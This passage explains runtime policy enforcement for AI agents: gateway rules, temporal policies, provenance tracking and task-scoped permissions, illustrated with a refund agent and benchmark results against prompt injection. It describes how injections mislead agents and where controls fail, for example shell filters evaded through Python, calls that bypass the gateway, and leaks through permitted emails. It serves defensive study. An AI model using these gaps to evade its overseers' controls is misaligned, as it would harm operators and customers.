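The gateway can rely on the refund amount even though the model writes it, because the payment system pays exactly the amount that the gateway checked. The payment system does not need the order date, so a false date releases the same money as a true one. If the model misreads the year, or a prompt injection makes it enter yesterday's date, the refund for the 120-day-old order goes through. AWS writes that its version of the rule denies any refund more than 90 days after the order date, but that rule also reads the date from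 the model's arguments, so this is true only when the model has copied the date correctly.

The shop can close this gap by having ordinary software fetch the date from the order record and add it to the request before the gateway evaluates the rules. The same software should also fetch the price. The shop's written policy limits a refund to what the customer paid, but the current rules would allow a £49 refund on a £38 kettle.

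### Finding mistakes in the rules

Cedar has no loops and no operations that change stored data, so a program can translate its rules into logical formulas and work out what they allow for every possible request, whereas testing can only try a sample. In an AWS example, a rule permits a refund if the customer's tier is Gold *and* Platinum, when it should say *or*. No customer has both tiers, so the analysis reports that the rule can never permit anything. It also reports conditions that are always true, such as a discount rule that applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items.

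An edit can make a rule more permissive while seeming, even to a careful reader, to make it stricter. Another of AWS's rules permits a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An edited version applies that exception only if the order includes a limited-edition product *and* exceeds 200 items. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but the exception applies less often, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount it didn't qualify for before. When AWS's tool compares the two versions, it labels the discount rule "more permissive" and the unchanged refund rule "equivalent".

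The analysis cannot check whether a consistent rule is the one the company wanted. If somebody types £500 instead of £50, the rule is still consistent. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small error of this kind. The stated requirement is a limit of $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A person has to notice the error or test the rule at the limit.

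AgentCore uses related reasoning to hide tools. When an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would refuse whatever the arguments. For a visitor who has not signed in, the list might omit `read_order` but include `issue_refund`, as long as the rules permit some refunds. The main benefit of the shorter list is fewer wasted attempts, since the rules would block calls to the hidden tools anyway. AWS argues that an agent cannot attempt to use a tool it does not know exists, but this is slightly overstated, because a hostile web page could mention the tool by name and the model could then write a call to it.

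### Attacks with and without rules

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much rules of this kind reduce successful attacks. Each rule in Progent's language names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, including numerical limits, lists of accepted values and text patterns. The program checks `forbid` rules first, then `allow` rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. Each rule also has a fallback for refused calls, which can end the run, ask the user to decide, or return a message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the task. The shop could use the fallback to refer a £380 refund to a member of staff for a decision. When somebody changes the rules, a solver checks whether the new version allows any call that the old one refused. If it does, the change needs approval.

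The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and a language model drafted most of the rules from each user's request. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.4 to 76.3 percent, according to figures from Progent's second version cited by Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) in *NOMOS*. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, with little change in tasks completed. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped those attacks too.

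Yu and colleagues ran Progent again on AgentDojo's banking tasks, alongside their own system, NOMOS. They used a much smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, both as the agent and to draft Progent's rules, and got weaker results for Progent:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
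| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

This is a competitor's test with only 16 user tasks, too few to establish that NOMOS completes more tasks than Progent when there is no attack. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent came in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. Rules drafted from such a request cannot specify the recipient's account, so they allowed the attacker's account number. NOMOS stopped these attacks with a standing rule that money may go only to accounts the user has named or paid before. In one of the two tasks, that rule also blocked the genuine payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

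### From written policy to rules

NOMOS turns a company's written policy into rules for a gateway. A program splits the policy into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each one, choosing from a fixed list of conditions that engineers wrote for that kind of business. The model does this five times, and the program keeps the rules that appear in a majority of attempts. Ordinary code then checks each rule against the tools' declared inputs and repairs or rejects any that cannot work. An airline's policy produced 79 candidate rules and 10 final rules, and a retailer's produced 53 candidates and 5 final rules. The gateway applies the compiled rules without a language model, taking about three microseconds per decision.

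The checks are necessary because a rule can be worded correctly and still not work. The retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate a customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. The checking code removed those two tools from the rule. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

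Other errors produce rules that work but differ in meaning from the policy. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed the structural checks. The researchers found the error when they replayed the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

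An error in the airline rules passed every check. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule against all use of the tool that changes flights, but that tool also upgrades the cabin, which the policy allows. The rules the researchers wrote by hand for comparison contained the same mistake, so having a person translate the policy might not have prevented it.

A written policy can be ambiguous. The airline required explicit confirmation before changes to a booking, which could mean that every change needs its own "yes" or that one "yes" can cover a list of changes. Of the changes made by an agent without a gateway, 66.3 percent broke the policy under the first reading and 36.8 percent under the second. Somebody at the airline has to decide which reading it meant. AWS gives simpler examples of wording that does not translate reliably into rules, such as transfers of a "reasonable"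 amount, or permission when "A or B and C" holds.

The customer-service shop would have this problem with its first clause, which allows refunds for orders that arrive damaged, late or not at all. Software can use the delivery record to check whether a parcel was late, but nothing in the call or the records shows whether the kettle was cracked. A gateway can therefore enforce the refund limit, but the agent or staff must judge whether the reason for the refund is valid.

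Even with these losses, Yu and colleagues found that the rules greatly reduced policy violations on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline, when every change is counted as having a "yes", and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. They judged violations using a separate set of hand-written rules. More than half of the retailer's remaining violations involved two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. A missing rule is hard to notice in use because it never causes the gateway to refuse anything.

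With the gateway, the airline agent completed more tasks while making only a third as many changes. Its chance of succeeding four times in a row on the same task rose from 21.2 to 34.4 percent, because forbidden changes had been spoiling the bookings and a refusal gave the agent a chance to correct itself. The number of tasks completed for the retailer did not change significantly.

The rules reduced task completion much more in some kinds of work than in others. On AgentDojo, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 5 percentage points for travel, 8 for banking and 22.5 for office work. For messaging on Slack, a workplace chat service, it fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. The main rule there allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. Slack users often ask, for example, for a summary of an article a colleague has posted, and the rule can't distinguish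 a link in a colleague's message from one planted by an attacker. The shop's agent mostly acts on the customer's own orders and address, which resembles the banking tasks, so a similar rule might reduce its task completion only slightly. An agent that answered suppliers' emails and followed their links could lose most of its usefulness.

### Calls that are hard to judge

A gateway checks a call's tool name, its arguments and the identity behind it. This works well for `issue_refund`, which does one thing. If the shop also gave its agent a command shell, which runs any text command on a computer, the tool's name would indicate almost nothing about what a call does, because the argument is itself a program.

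Rules for shells often search the text for forbidden commands. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes how easily this fails. A rule may block the usual commands for opening a certain file, but the agent can start Python from the shell and open the file from there. In March 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had a fault that made it check only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones.

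Their alternative is to have the agent write its programs in a language whose type system, which checks how pieces of code fit together, also tracks effects such as writing a file. The developer supplies a set of approved functions. A program may do any calculation, but a checker rejects it before it runs if it could affect the outside world except through those functions. For example, the function that reads files accepts only a special token for a folder the developer has approved. The agent cannot create such a token from text, so it cannot name a file elsewhere. Some limits, such as keeping paths inside the folder, still need a check while the program runs.

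Zhou and colleagues tested their system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The benchmark's ordinary attacks failed against all four models even without a policy, so the researchers forced part of the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. With the policies on, ELBA resisted all 735 of these attacks on each model. With them off, between 114 and 310 succeeded. The policies also blocked legitimate work, and the agents completed 40 to 48 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 67 to 76 percent without policies. A company also has to write the surrounding application in a suitable language, in this case Haskell. That is a lot of work for a company that only wants to automate refunds, which would do better not to give its agent a shell.

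A tool with a narrow name may still do more than its description covers. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a `write_file` tool that saves a file but also sends usage data to an outside service. A gateway would allow the call because both the tool and the file name are permitted. In the shop, `lookup_customer` might come from a software supplier that quietly logs every search.

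The Brown University researchers propose analysing a tool's code to list everything it could do to files and networks. Code analysis alone is too cautious, because a tool that writes to whatever location it receives could overwrite anything. Tool developers therefore wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, which enforces limits that the agent's software sends with each call. The analysis verifies that they have done this and that the tool cannot alter the limits. In three programming scenarios, each with an acceptable and a harmful version, the combination was right in all six cases. Code analysis alone was right in five, and a single sandbox around all the tools was right in three.

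The method has only been demonstrated on six replayed cases, and the prototype handles only tools written in Rust. The method also requires the tool's developer to add the sandboxes and the supplier to prove that it is running the code the program analysed. Until suppliers offer that proof, the shop can protect itself only by choosing suppliers carefully and sending each tool as little data as possible.

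A gateway can control only the calls that pass through it. AWS promises enforcement only for traffic routed through its gateway, and Shi and colleagues warn that Progent, when installed as a separate relay, cannot control tools built into the agent. If the shop's agent can run code on a machine that also stores the payment provider's key, the model can write a few lines that pay a refund of any size directly. The shop should keep that key in the gateway and block the agent's machine from connecting to anything but the gateway. The payment provider will then reject any request that bypasses the gateway, because the request will lack the key.

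Email is harder, because a call can satisfy every rule and still do damage through its text. The shop permits messages to the customer's address on file, but such a message might promise £500 in compensation, insult her, or include a link from a hostile web page. In one of Yu and colleagues' travel tests, a permitted email leaked the user's passport and credit card numbers. The user had asked the agent to email a particular address, and a planted instruction led the agent to send them there. The policy prohibited sending such details only to addresses the user had not named, so the gateway allowed the email.

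Rules can take some account of content. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that refuse a call if a separate checker gives it too high a score for unsafe content or signs of an attack. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point now supplies checks for prompt attacks, moderated content, personal data and unknown links. Because the score is an estimate, a rule that applies its threshold consistently will still allow some harmful emails and block some harmless ones.

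For routine messages, the shop can avoid the problem by replacing `send_email` with a narrower tool that only sends refund confirmations. The agent would supply only the order number, and ordinary software would fill in a template with the customer's address and the amount the payment system had paid. The agent could not then promise money the shop had not sent or add a link. Unusual complaints would still need free text, and staff could read those replies before they go out.

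## Rules that depend on what the agent did and read earlier

A rule that checks one tool call at a time cannot stop harm that builds up over several calls. Suppose a customer persuades the shop's agent to pay forty refunds of £45. Each is below the £50 limit, so the gateway allows them all and the shop loses £1,800. Or suppose the agent can look up customers and email couriers about late parcels. Each action is harmless alone, but an email written after a lookup can carry the customer's record to an outsider. To catch either case, the gateway has to keep a history of earlier calls and apply rules that refer to it.

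### An approval and a running total

AWS added such rules to AgentCore in the summer of 2026 and calls them temporal policies. Companies write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar, so existing Cedar rules keep working. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists the events the gateway stores for each call: a request, then a response if the tool succeeds, or an error if the gateway refuses the call or the tool fails. A rule selects earlier events by tool, argument, result and age. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, `formerly within` is true if a matching event happened in a given period, and `since within` is true if a condition has held since some event in that period. Other operators count events or add up their amounts.

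The shop's written policy requires a member of staff to approve any refund above £50. To enforce this, the shop can give the agent a sixth tool, `approve_refund`, which puts the question to a supervisor and returns the answer. It then replaces the `permit` rule that stopped at £50 with one that covers all refunds, and adds a rule modelled on AWS's examples:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
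when { context.input.amount > 50 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The gateway takes the supervisor's answer from the tool's recorded response, so a prompt injection cannot create an approval by making the model claim one. Suppose a supervisor approves £380 for order 1182 at 14:05:

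| Proposed refund | Result |
|---|---|
| £380 on order 1182 at 14:20 | Runs |
| £390 on order 1182 at 14:20 | Refused, because the amount differs |
| £380 on order 1190 at 14:20 | Refused, because the order differs |
| £380 on order 1182 at 15:10 | Refused, because the approval is 65 minutes old |

The approval would also cover a second refund of £380 on order 1182 at 14:30, because the first refund does not use it up. The shop can prevent this with `since within`. The condition becomes "no refund on this order has completed since a matching approval in the past hour", which is true for the first refund and false for the second.

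Another rule caps the total that the agent can refund in a session, here at £500:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long). (
    (sum pounds for (pounds: Long), (moment: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: pounds } && tp(moment)
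      ))) == refunded && refunded > 500
  )
};
```

The expression `tp(moment)` attaches a point in time to each refund, so two refunds of £45 count separately. The sum includes the refund the agent is now requesting. When the agent tries its forty refunds, eleven go through, for a total of £495. The twelfth would bring the total to £540, so the gateway refuses it. A cap of £150 would reduce the loss further, but it would also block the £380 refund that the supervisor approved, since `forbid` overrides everything else.

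The cap has to be calculated from requests rather than responses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. If the rule adds up responses, all three go through, because no transfer has finished and the total is still zero. If it adds up requests, it blocks the third. The single-use approval above has to be checked against responses, because a refund's own request would otherwise count as an earlier refund. Two simultaneous refunds of £380 might therefore both pass that check, but the £500 cap would stop the second.

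AWS's pages differ on whether denied requests count. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a refund that the gateway denied still counts towards a limit on attempts. The reference documentation lists a request event for each authorised request and an error event for each denied one. If denied requests count, the twelfth refund brings the total to £540 and the agent can't refund anything more in that session for up to a day. If they don't, the total stays at £495 and a £5 refund still goes through. The shop should test this before it relies on the cap.

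Rules about history are also easy to get wrong. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sets out seven controls for a private bank's agent, and several do not work as printed. Some trade conditions are in separate `permit` rules, but a call needs only one matching `permit`. A $30,000 trade without the required approval would therefore go through if the agent had fetched a market price in the past 30 seconds. Another rule is meant to withdraw trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from the bank's adviser, but its condition is reversed, so it grants them at that point. The rule that caps total trades adds up a field from the price lookups rather than from the trades.

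Cedar's analysis tools could help a company find logical mistakes in ordinary rules, but InfoQ reports that they do not support temporal conditions, so the company has to test rules that use them. AgentCore has a log-only mode that records what a rule would have decided without enforcing it. The shop could run a rule like the bank's in this mode for a week before relying on it.

### Where a session ends

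The application that calls the gateway chooses an identifier for each session, and a new identifier starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a session limit therefore does not stop a caller who controls the identifier. The shop's own software should set the identifier, never the model. Even then, if each conversation is a separate session, a customer who opens ten conversations gets ten allowances of £500. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends one session per conversation for most uses, and one identifier per customer where a limit has to hold across conversations. With one identifier per customer, all of that customer's requests, even unrelated ones, count towards the same total.

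Neither choice can enforce the shop's limit of £3,000 a day across all customers. The gateway combines the identifier with the signed-in user's identity, so two customers with the same identifier still have separate histories. AWS lists caps that span sessions among the rules its system cannot enforce. The shop's payment system would have to track the daily total.

A rule in Dogwood can look back at most 24 hours, so it cannot enforce a limit of one goodwill payment a month. The window runs back from the present moment and does not restart at midnight. Windows tied to the clock are planned.

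Changing a temporal rule ends every open session, because the stored history may no longer fit the new rules. The next call fails, and the application has to start again with an empty history. Supervisors then have to repeat recent approvals, and running totals return to zero. If the shop notices an attack and lowers the cap from £500 to £200, an attacker who has already taken £495 can take another £200. An emergency stop should therefore use a plain `forbid` rule, which needs no history.

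### Fixing only the order that matters

A rule can also limit what an agent sends based on what it has read. In one of AWS's examples, a hospital's agent can't send outside messages for the rest of the session once it has read a patient's record. This would be too strict for the shop, whose agent looks up a customer in almost every run and then has to email her. The shop needs a narrower rule that allows `send_email` only if the address matches one that `lookup_customer` returned earlier in the session. AWS uses the same pattern to let an agent transfer money only to an account it has already looked up. The shop's agent must now look up the customer before emailing her, but it can still search the web, read two orders or do neither in between. To contact couriers, it would need a separate tool that sends a fixed message with a parcel number.

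Dogwood states each required order as a separate rule. A policy can instead describe all the sequences that the agent may follow, as Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, propose. Their notation extends regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. A policy for the kettle could be:

```
lookup_customer . ((read_order . issue_refund) || search_web*) . send_email
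```

A dot means "then", and a star means "any number of times, including none". The double bar lets the steps on its two sides mix in any order, as long as each side keeps its own order. The agent must start with the lookup, read the order before it pays, and email the customer last, but it can search the web at any point between the lookup and the email. If it searches at most twice, the line allows ten sequences. If the agent tries to pay before it has read the order, Sapien blocks the call and returns an error explaining the problem, so the agent can continue with a permitted step.

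Sapien can also compare arguments with earlier results, for instance by requiring that the refund not exceed the price `read_order` returned. Sometimes a call fits more than one part of a policy. If a customer wants a refund on a kettle and a delivery date for a toaster, the first `read_order` could belong to either request. Sapien tracks both possibilities and discards one when a later call contradicts it.

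A language model drafts each policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything from outside. Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks that can take dozens of steps. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and looked for any permitted sequence that achieved the attacker's goal. This is harsher than the usual test, in which the model may simply ignore the planted instruction. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools drawn up for each task:

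| | Attacks blocked by a tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs, so a tool list has to permit those tools. But the tool list doesn't check arguments or history, so part of Sapien's advantage may come from limits on arguments that an ordinary Cedar rule could also express. The test does not separate the effect of those limits from the effect of using history.

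Sapien had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. Compared with runs without a policy, they finished one to five fewer tasks on AgentDojo, and on a 20-task sample from Toolathlon, four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs instead of 45. Most failures came from wrong guesses about data that the drafting model had not seen. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

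More than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent wrote. A policy can fix the recipient of an email and the step at which the agent sends it, but code cannot determine whether a summary is faithful. Sapien can use a language model to check this, though the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool the model.

Drafting a policy also took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, which is a long time for a customer to wait in a chat window. Checking a call against the finished policy took less than a millisecond when no language model was involved. Since the shop handles the same few kinds of request every day, it could have its staff review one policy for each kind and then reuse those policies.

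### Where the data came from

A rule about the order of tool calls does not check who supplied their arguments. Suppose the customer asks where to return her kettle, and the agent finds a web page with a false returns address and emails her order details there. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) call this data injection in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. A filter that looks for planted instructions would probably miss it, because the page contains none.

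Conventional software can label untrusted data and copy the label whenever a program copies the data. This doesn't work inside a language model, because every word in its context can influence every word it generates, so nobody can tell how much of an email address it writes came from a web page. Kim and colleagues solve this by splitting the agent in two, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that uses the powerful tools. The trusted half can issue refunds and send email, but when a search returns a page, the software replaces the text with an identifier. The untrusted half can read the text but has only restricted access to tools. If the trusted half passes the identifier to a powerful tool, the software checks where the data came from before allowing the call to run.

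On AgentDojo, this design raised a combined score for completing tasks while resisting attacks from 27.84 to 55.67 percent. On a set of operating-system tasks, the score rose from 2.63 percent without protection to 67.79 percent. No attack succeeded on either benchmark. But in the shop, the half that writes the reply would no longer see the recall notice, so someone would have to decide which facts from the notice it may receive.

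*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent in one piece and labels each recorded value with its origin, such as the user's request, a web page or a tool's result. Before a call runs, the software compares the call's arguments with the recorded values. If the address in `send_email` matches one from a web page, the argument inherits the label "untrusted". PACE then looks for a path from untrusted data to an unsafe effect and proposes a way to cut it, usually by blocking the call. A separate check compares the call's effects with what the user's own request authorised. The kettle customer's request for a refund does not authorise an email to a stranger, wherever the address came from.

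The two checks had very different costs when Li and colleagues switched them on and off in 1,167 test cases, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. The cases from AgentDojo gave these results:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Origin check alone | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority check alone | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The origin check blocked so much because PACE treats everything a tool returns as untrusted. The amount of the kettle refund comes from `read_order`, so applying the labels strictly would block that refund too. The authority check blocked all the same attacks but let most of the work proceed, and the full system added no security benefit in the experiment. For a shop with a clear list of what each kind of request permits, authority rules are the better place to start. The shop could then add labels for a few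 sources, such as web pages and customers' free-text notes on orders.

Across eight full benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences, and tied for lowest in another 14. But on an enhanced version of the InjecAgent benchmark, 30.77 percent of attacks still succeeded against an OpenAI model, down from 50.5 percent without a defence. Utility fell by at most three points on the full benchmarks, but in the smaller experiment the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 66.7 to 33.3 percent.

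Li and colleagues also prove that a cut path stays cut if the labels are complete and certain other assumptions hold. The proof does not cover the version they tested, which restores a blocked call if the authority check approves it. The labels can also be incomplete. PACE detects a protected value in several standard encodings, but can miss one that the model has paraphrased, translated or split between two calls.

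### What no monitor can enforce

Better software could repair some of these gaps. Others would remain in any system that only watches an agent and stops it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. The monitor sees the steps so far and cannot see the future or any other run. Let $\sigma$ be a run, which may be finite or endless, let $\tau$ be a finite sequence of steps, and let $\hat P$ be the test that the monitor applies. An enforceable policy has to judge each run separately, and it has to satisfy two further conditions:

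$$\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma:\ \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$$

$$\neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\hat P(\sigma[..i])$$

Under the first formula, no later step can repair a sequence that has broken the policy. Under the second, every run that breaks the policy does so after some finite number of steps $i$, so there is a moment when the monitor can act. Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties, and they have the form "this never happens". "No email after reading a file" is one, and Schneider's monitor for it needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on blocks every email. A gateway that refuses a call and lets the agent try another is no more powerful than one that halts the agent.

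Because the monitor must judge each run separately, it cannot enforce an exact ban on leaks. Suppose the agent writes to a courier, "Please deliver after six." Whether this reveals anything from the customer's record depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different, which the monitor cannot determine from one run. It can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as no free text to couriers after a lookup, which also blocks harmless messages. PACE's origin check had the same difficulty.

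Blocking calls cannot enforce the rule "every refused customer is told why". However many calls the agent makes after turning down a refund, the next one could be the email to the customer, so the monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken the rule. If it halts the agent anyway, it prevents the email that the rule requires. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Similarly, the shop could forbid every call after a refusal except an email to that customer, and the agent could still stop without sending it. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Sapien, which does nothing if a prompt injection makes the agent give up. Dogwood's planned features include rules about what must eventually happen, but a gateway that can only allow or refuse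 calls could not guarantee that agents follow them.

A deadline helps only partly. With "within ten minutes of the refusal", the monitor can identify when the agent has broken the rule, but it can only report the failure because it cannot stop the clock. With "within five tool calls", the monitor can enforce the rule by halting the agent before the sixth call. Halting prevents a violation, but the customer still hears nothing from the agent.

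The shop therefore needs software that can act as well as block. That software needs a record of each refusal, but an agent can turn a customer down in its closing message without calling any tool, which leaves the gateway with no event to work from. The shop can add a `refuse_refund` tool that requires a reason from a fixed list, and instruct the agent to use it for every refusal. When the run ends, or after ten minutes without a call, ordinary code checks whether the agent has sent an explanation. If not, the code fills in a template with the reason and sends it to the customer's address on file. The check will still miss refusals that the agent never recorded, so staff have to look for them by comparing refund requests with the payments and refusals on record.

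## Permissions drawn up for each task

A standing policy applies to every run, so it has to permit whatever any legitimate task might need. The shop's agent sometimes issues refunds, so its rules allow refunds of up to £50 even while it is answering a question about delivery times. If it reads a prompt injection on a web page during that conversation, it can issue a refund that nobody requested.

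*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much of this surplus access a company could remove. The study used 600 invented office tasks, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed, and weighted the permissions by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9 percent of the weighted access. Adding a small model that chose permissions from each task's description removed 84.4 percent.

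The small model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11 percent, but it granted more unnecessary access. The 84.4 percent includes permissions the model wrongly removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100. The field has no agreed way to measure this trade-off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks blocked.

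### Permissions for one refund

Software should draw up each task's permissions from the request and the list of tools before the agent reads any outside content, so that text planted in that content cannot add permissions. Progent and Sapien both take this approach.

Suppose a member of staff tells the shop's agent, "Refund order 1182 if it arrived broken." The permissions might be:

| Tool | What this task permits |
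|---|---|
| `lookup_customer` | The customer who placed order 1182 |
| `read_order` | Order 1182 |
| `issue_refund` | One refund on order 1182, up to the price paid |
| `send_email` | That customer's address on file |
| `search_web` | Nothing |

The standing rules still apply, so a supervisor has to approve a refund above £50. A prompt injection can no longer make the agent refund a different order or write to a stranger. It could still make the agent refund an order that arrived intact, because code cannot check the condition "if it arrived broken".

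Suppose the record of order 1182 shows that the shop has already sent a replacement under order 1190. Before paying, the agent should read order 1190 to find out whether the replacement arrived. The permissions cover only order 1182, so the gateway blocks the read. The agent then has to pass a simple case to staff or risk refunding a customer who already has a working kettle.

The method also depends on an honest request. Staff wrote this one, but a customer who talks to the agent directly could ask for refunds on every order she has placed, and permissions derived from her message would cover them all. Task permissions should therefore never allow anything the standing policy forbids.

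### A plan checked by ordinary code

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a system in which a language model writes the permissions once and ordinary code applies them. The model reads the user's request, the agent's instructions and the full list of tools, and drafts a plan in about four seconds. The plan is a graph of goals. Each goal lists the tools the agent may use for it and can set conditions on their arguments. An arrow between two goals means the agent must complete one before starting the other.

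The model may fix an argument only if the request determines it. For the refund, the plan would fix the order number but leave the amount open, because the price is in a record the model has not seen. The standing rules would have to limit the amount.

Code then compares every call with the plan, which takes about six microseconds. It blocks a call if the tool is missing from the plan or an earlier goal is unfinished, and flags a call if its arguments break a condition. A second model, which Shavit calls a guardian, reviews the blocked and flagged calls and can release them. The guardian receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results. Planted text can reach it only if the agent has copied that text into an argument.

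In one test task, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to email an outsider. The plan lists only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks `send_email` and allows the two legitimate calls.

Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The recordings covered 97 tasks without an attack and 629 runs with one, and the main results come from 76 tasks set aside for testing. Attacks had succeeded in 45.7 percent of the attacked runs. The full set of checks, with no guardian, reduced this to 3.3 percent but also blocked or flagged at least one call in 40 percent of the tasks without an attack.

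Many of these false alarms were for harmless lookups. Before running the experiment, Shavit sorted the 69 tools by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that change or send something, and one that opens web pages. An injection that triggers a lookup does no damage until the agent changes or sends something, so the code can let the 44 reading tools pass and check only the rest. The table counts an attack as stopped if the code catches the first call that is more than a lookup, which is why the strictest version scores 2.0 percent here instead of 3.3.

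| What the plan restricts | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks blocked, every call checked | Legitimate tasks blocked, local reads pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Allowing local reads without a check did not change the number of successful attacks in any version. When Shavit also allowed the web-page tool without a check, successful attacks on the strictest version rose from 2.0 to 5.8 percent, because a web address can carry data out. The shop could let its agent read order 1190 without a check if the order belongs to the same customer, but it should keep checking `search_web`.

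Restrictions on the order of tool calls block the most legitimate work for each attack they prevent. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 conversations a day, one of which contains an attack, and the AgentDojo rates apply. The strictest version would stop one more attack about every six weeks than the version that restricts tools and arguments and lets local reads pass, but it would also block about 220 more legitimate conversations every day. A bank that moves millions might accept that, but the shop has little reason to because it already caps refunds at £500 per session.

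The 8.8 percent excludes calls that code only flags. When tools and arguments were restricted and local reads were allowed, 25.4 percent of legitimate tasks had a call that was blocked or needed review. In a test on one set of plans, the guardian reduced this share from 27.6 to 21.1 percent. It released 7 of 28 legitimate calls and none of the 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. About a fifth of legitimate tasks would still need a person's attention, which is too many for a shop that bought an agent to save staff time.

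### Old recordings and newer agents

Recordings cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have found another route to the attacker's goal, in which case the replays overstate the protection, or another way to finish the user's task, in which case they overstate the disruption. One of AgentDojo's built-in defences asks a model to choose the relevant tools before the run, and this defence was tested in live runs. Attacks succeeded in 6.5 percent of those runs, and the agent completed 69.7 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1 percent without a defence. A list of tools therefore provides much of the protection and may disrupt ordinary tasks less than the replays suggest. Shavit does not claim to beat this filter, although the plan's verdicts caught far more hijacked calls than the behavioural detectors tested in the same paper.

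The attacks are also dated. Shavit ran a small live pilot with GPT-5.2. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 attacked runs, but the agent never followed it. Because no attack succeeded, Shavit did not run the defended versions. Twenty runs are too few to conclude that the agent is immune, since an attack that works 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row.

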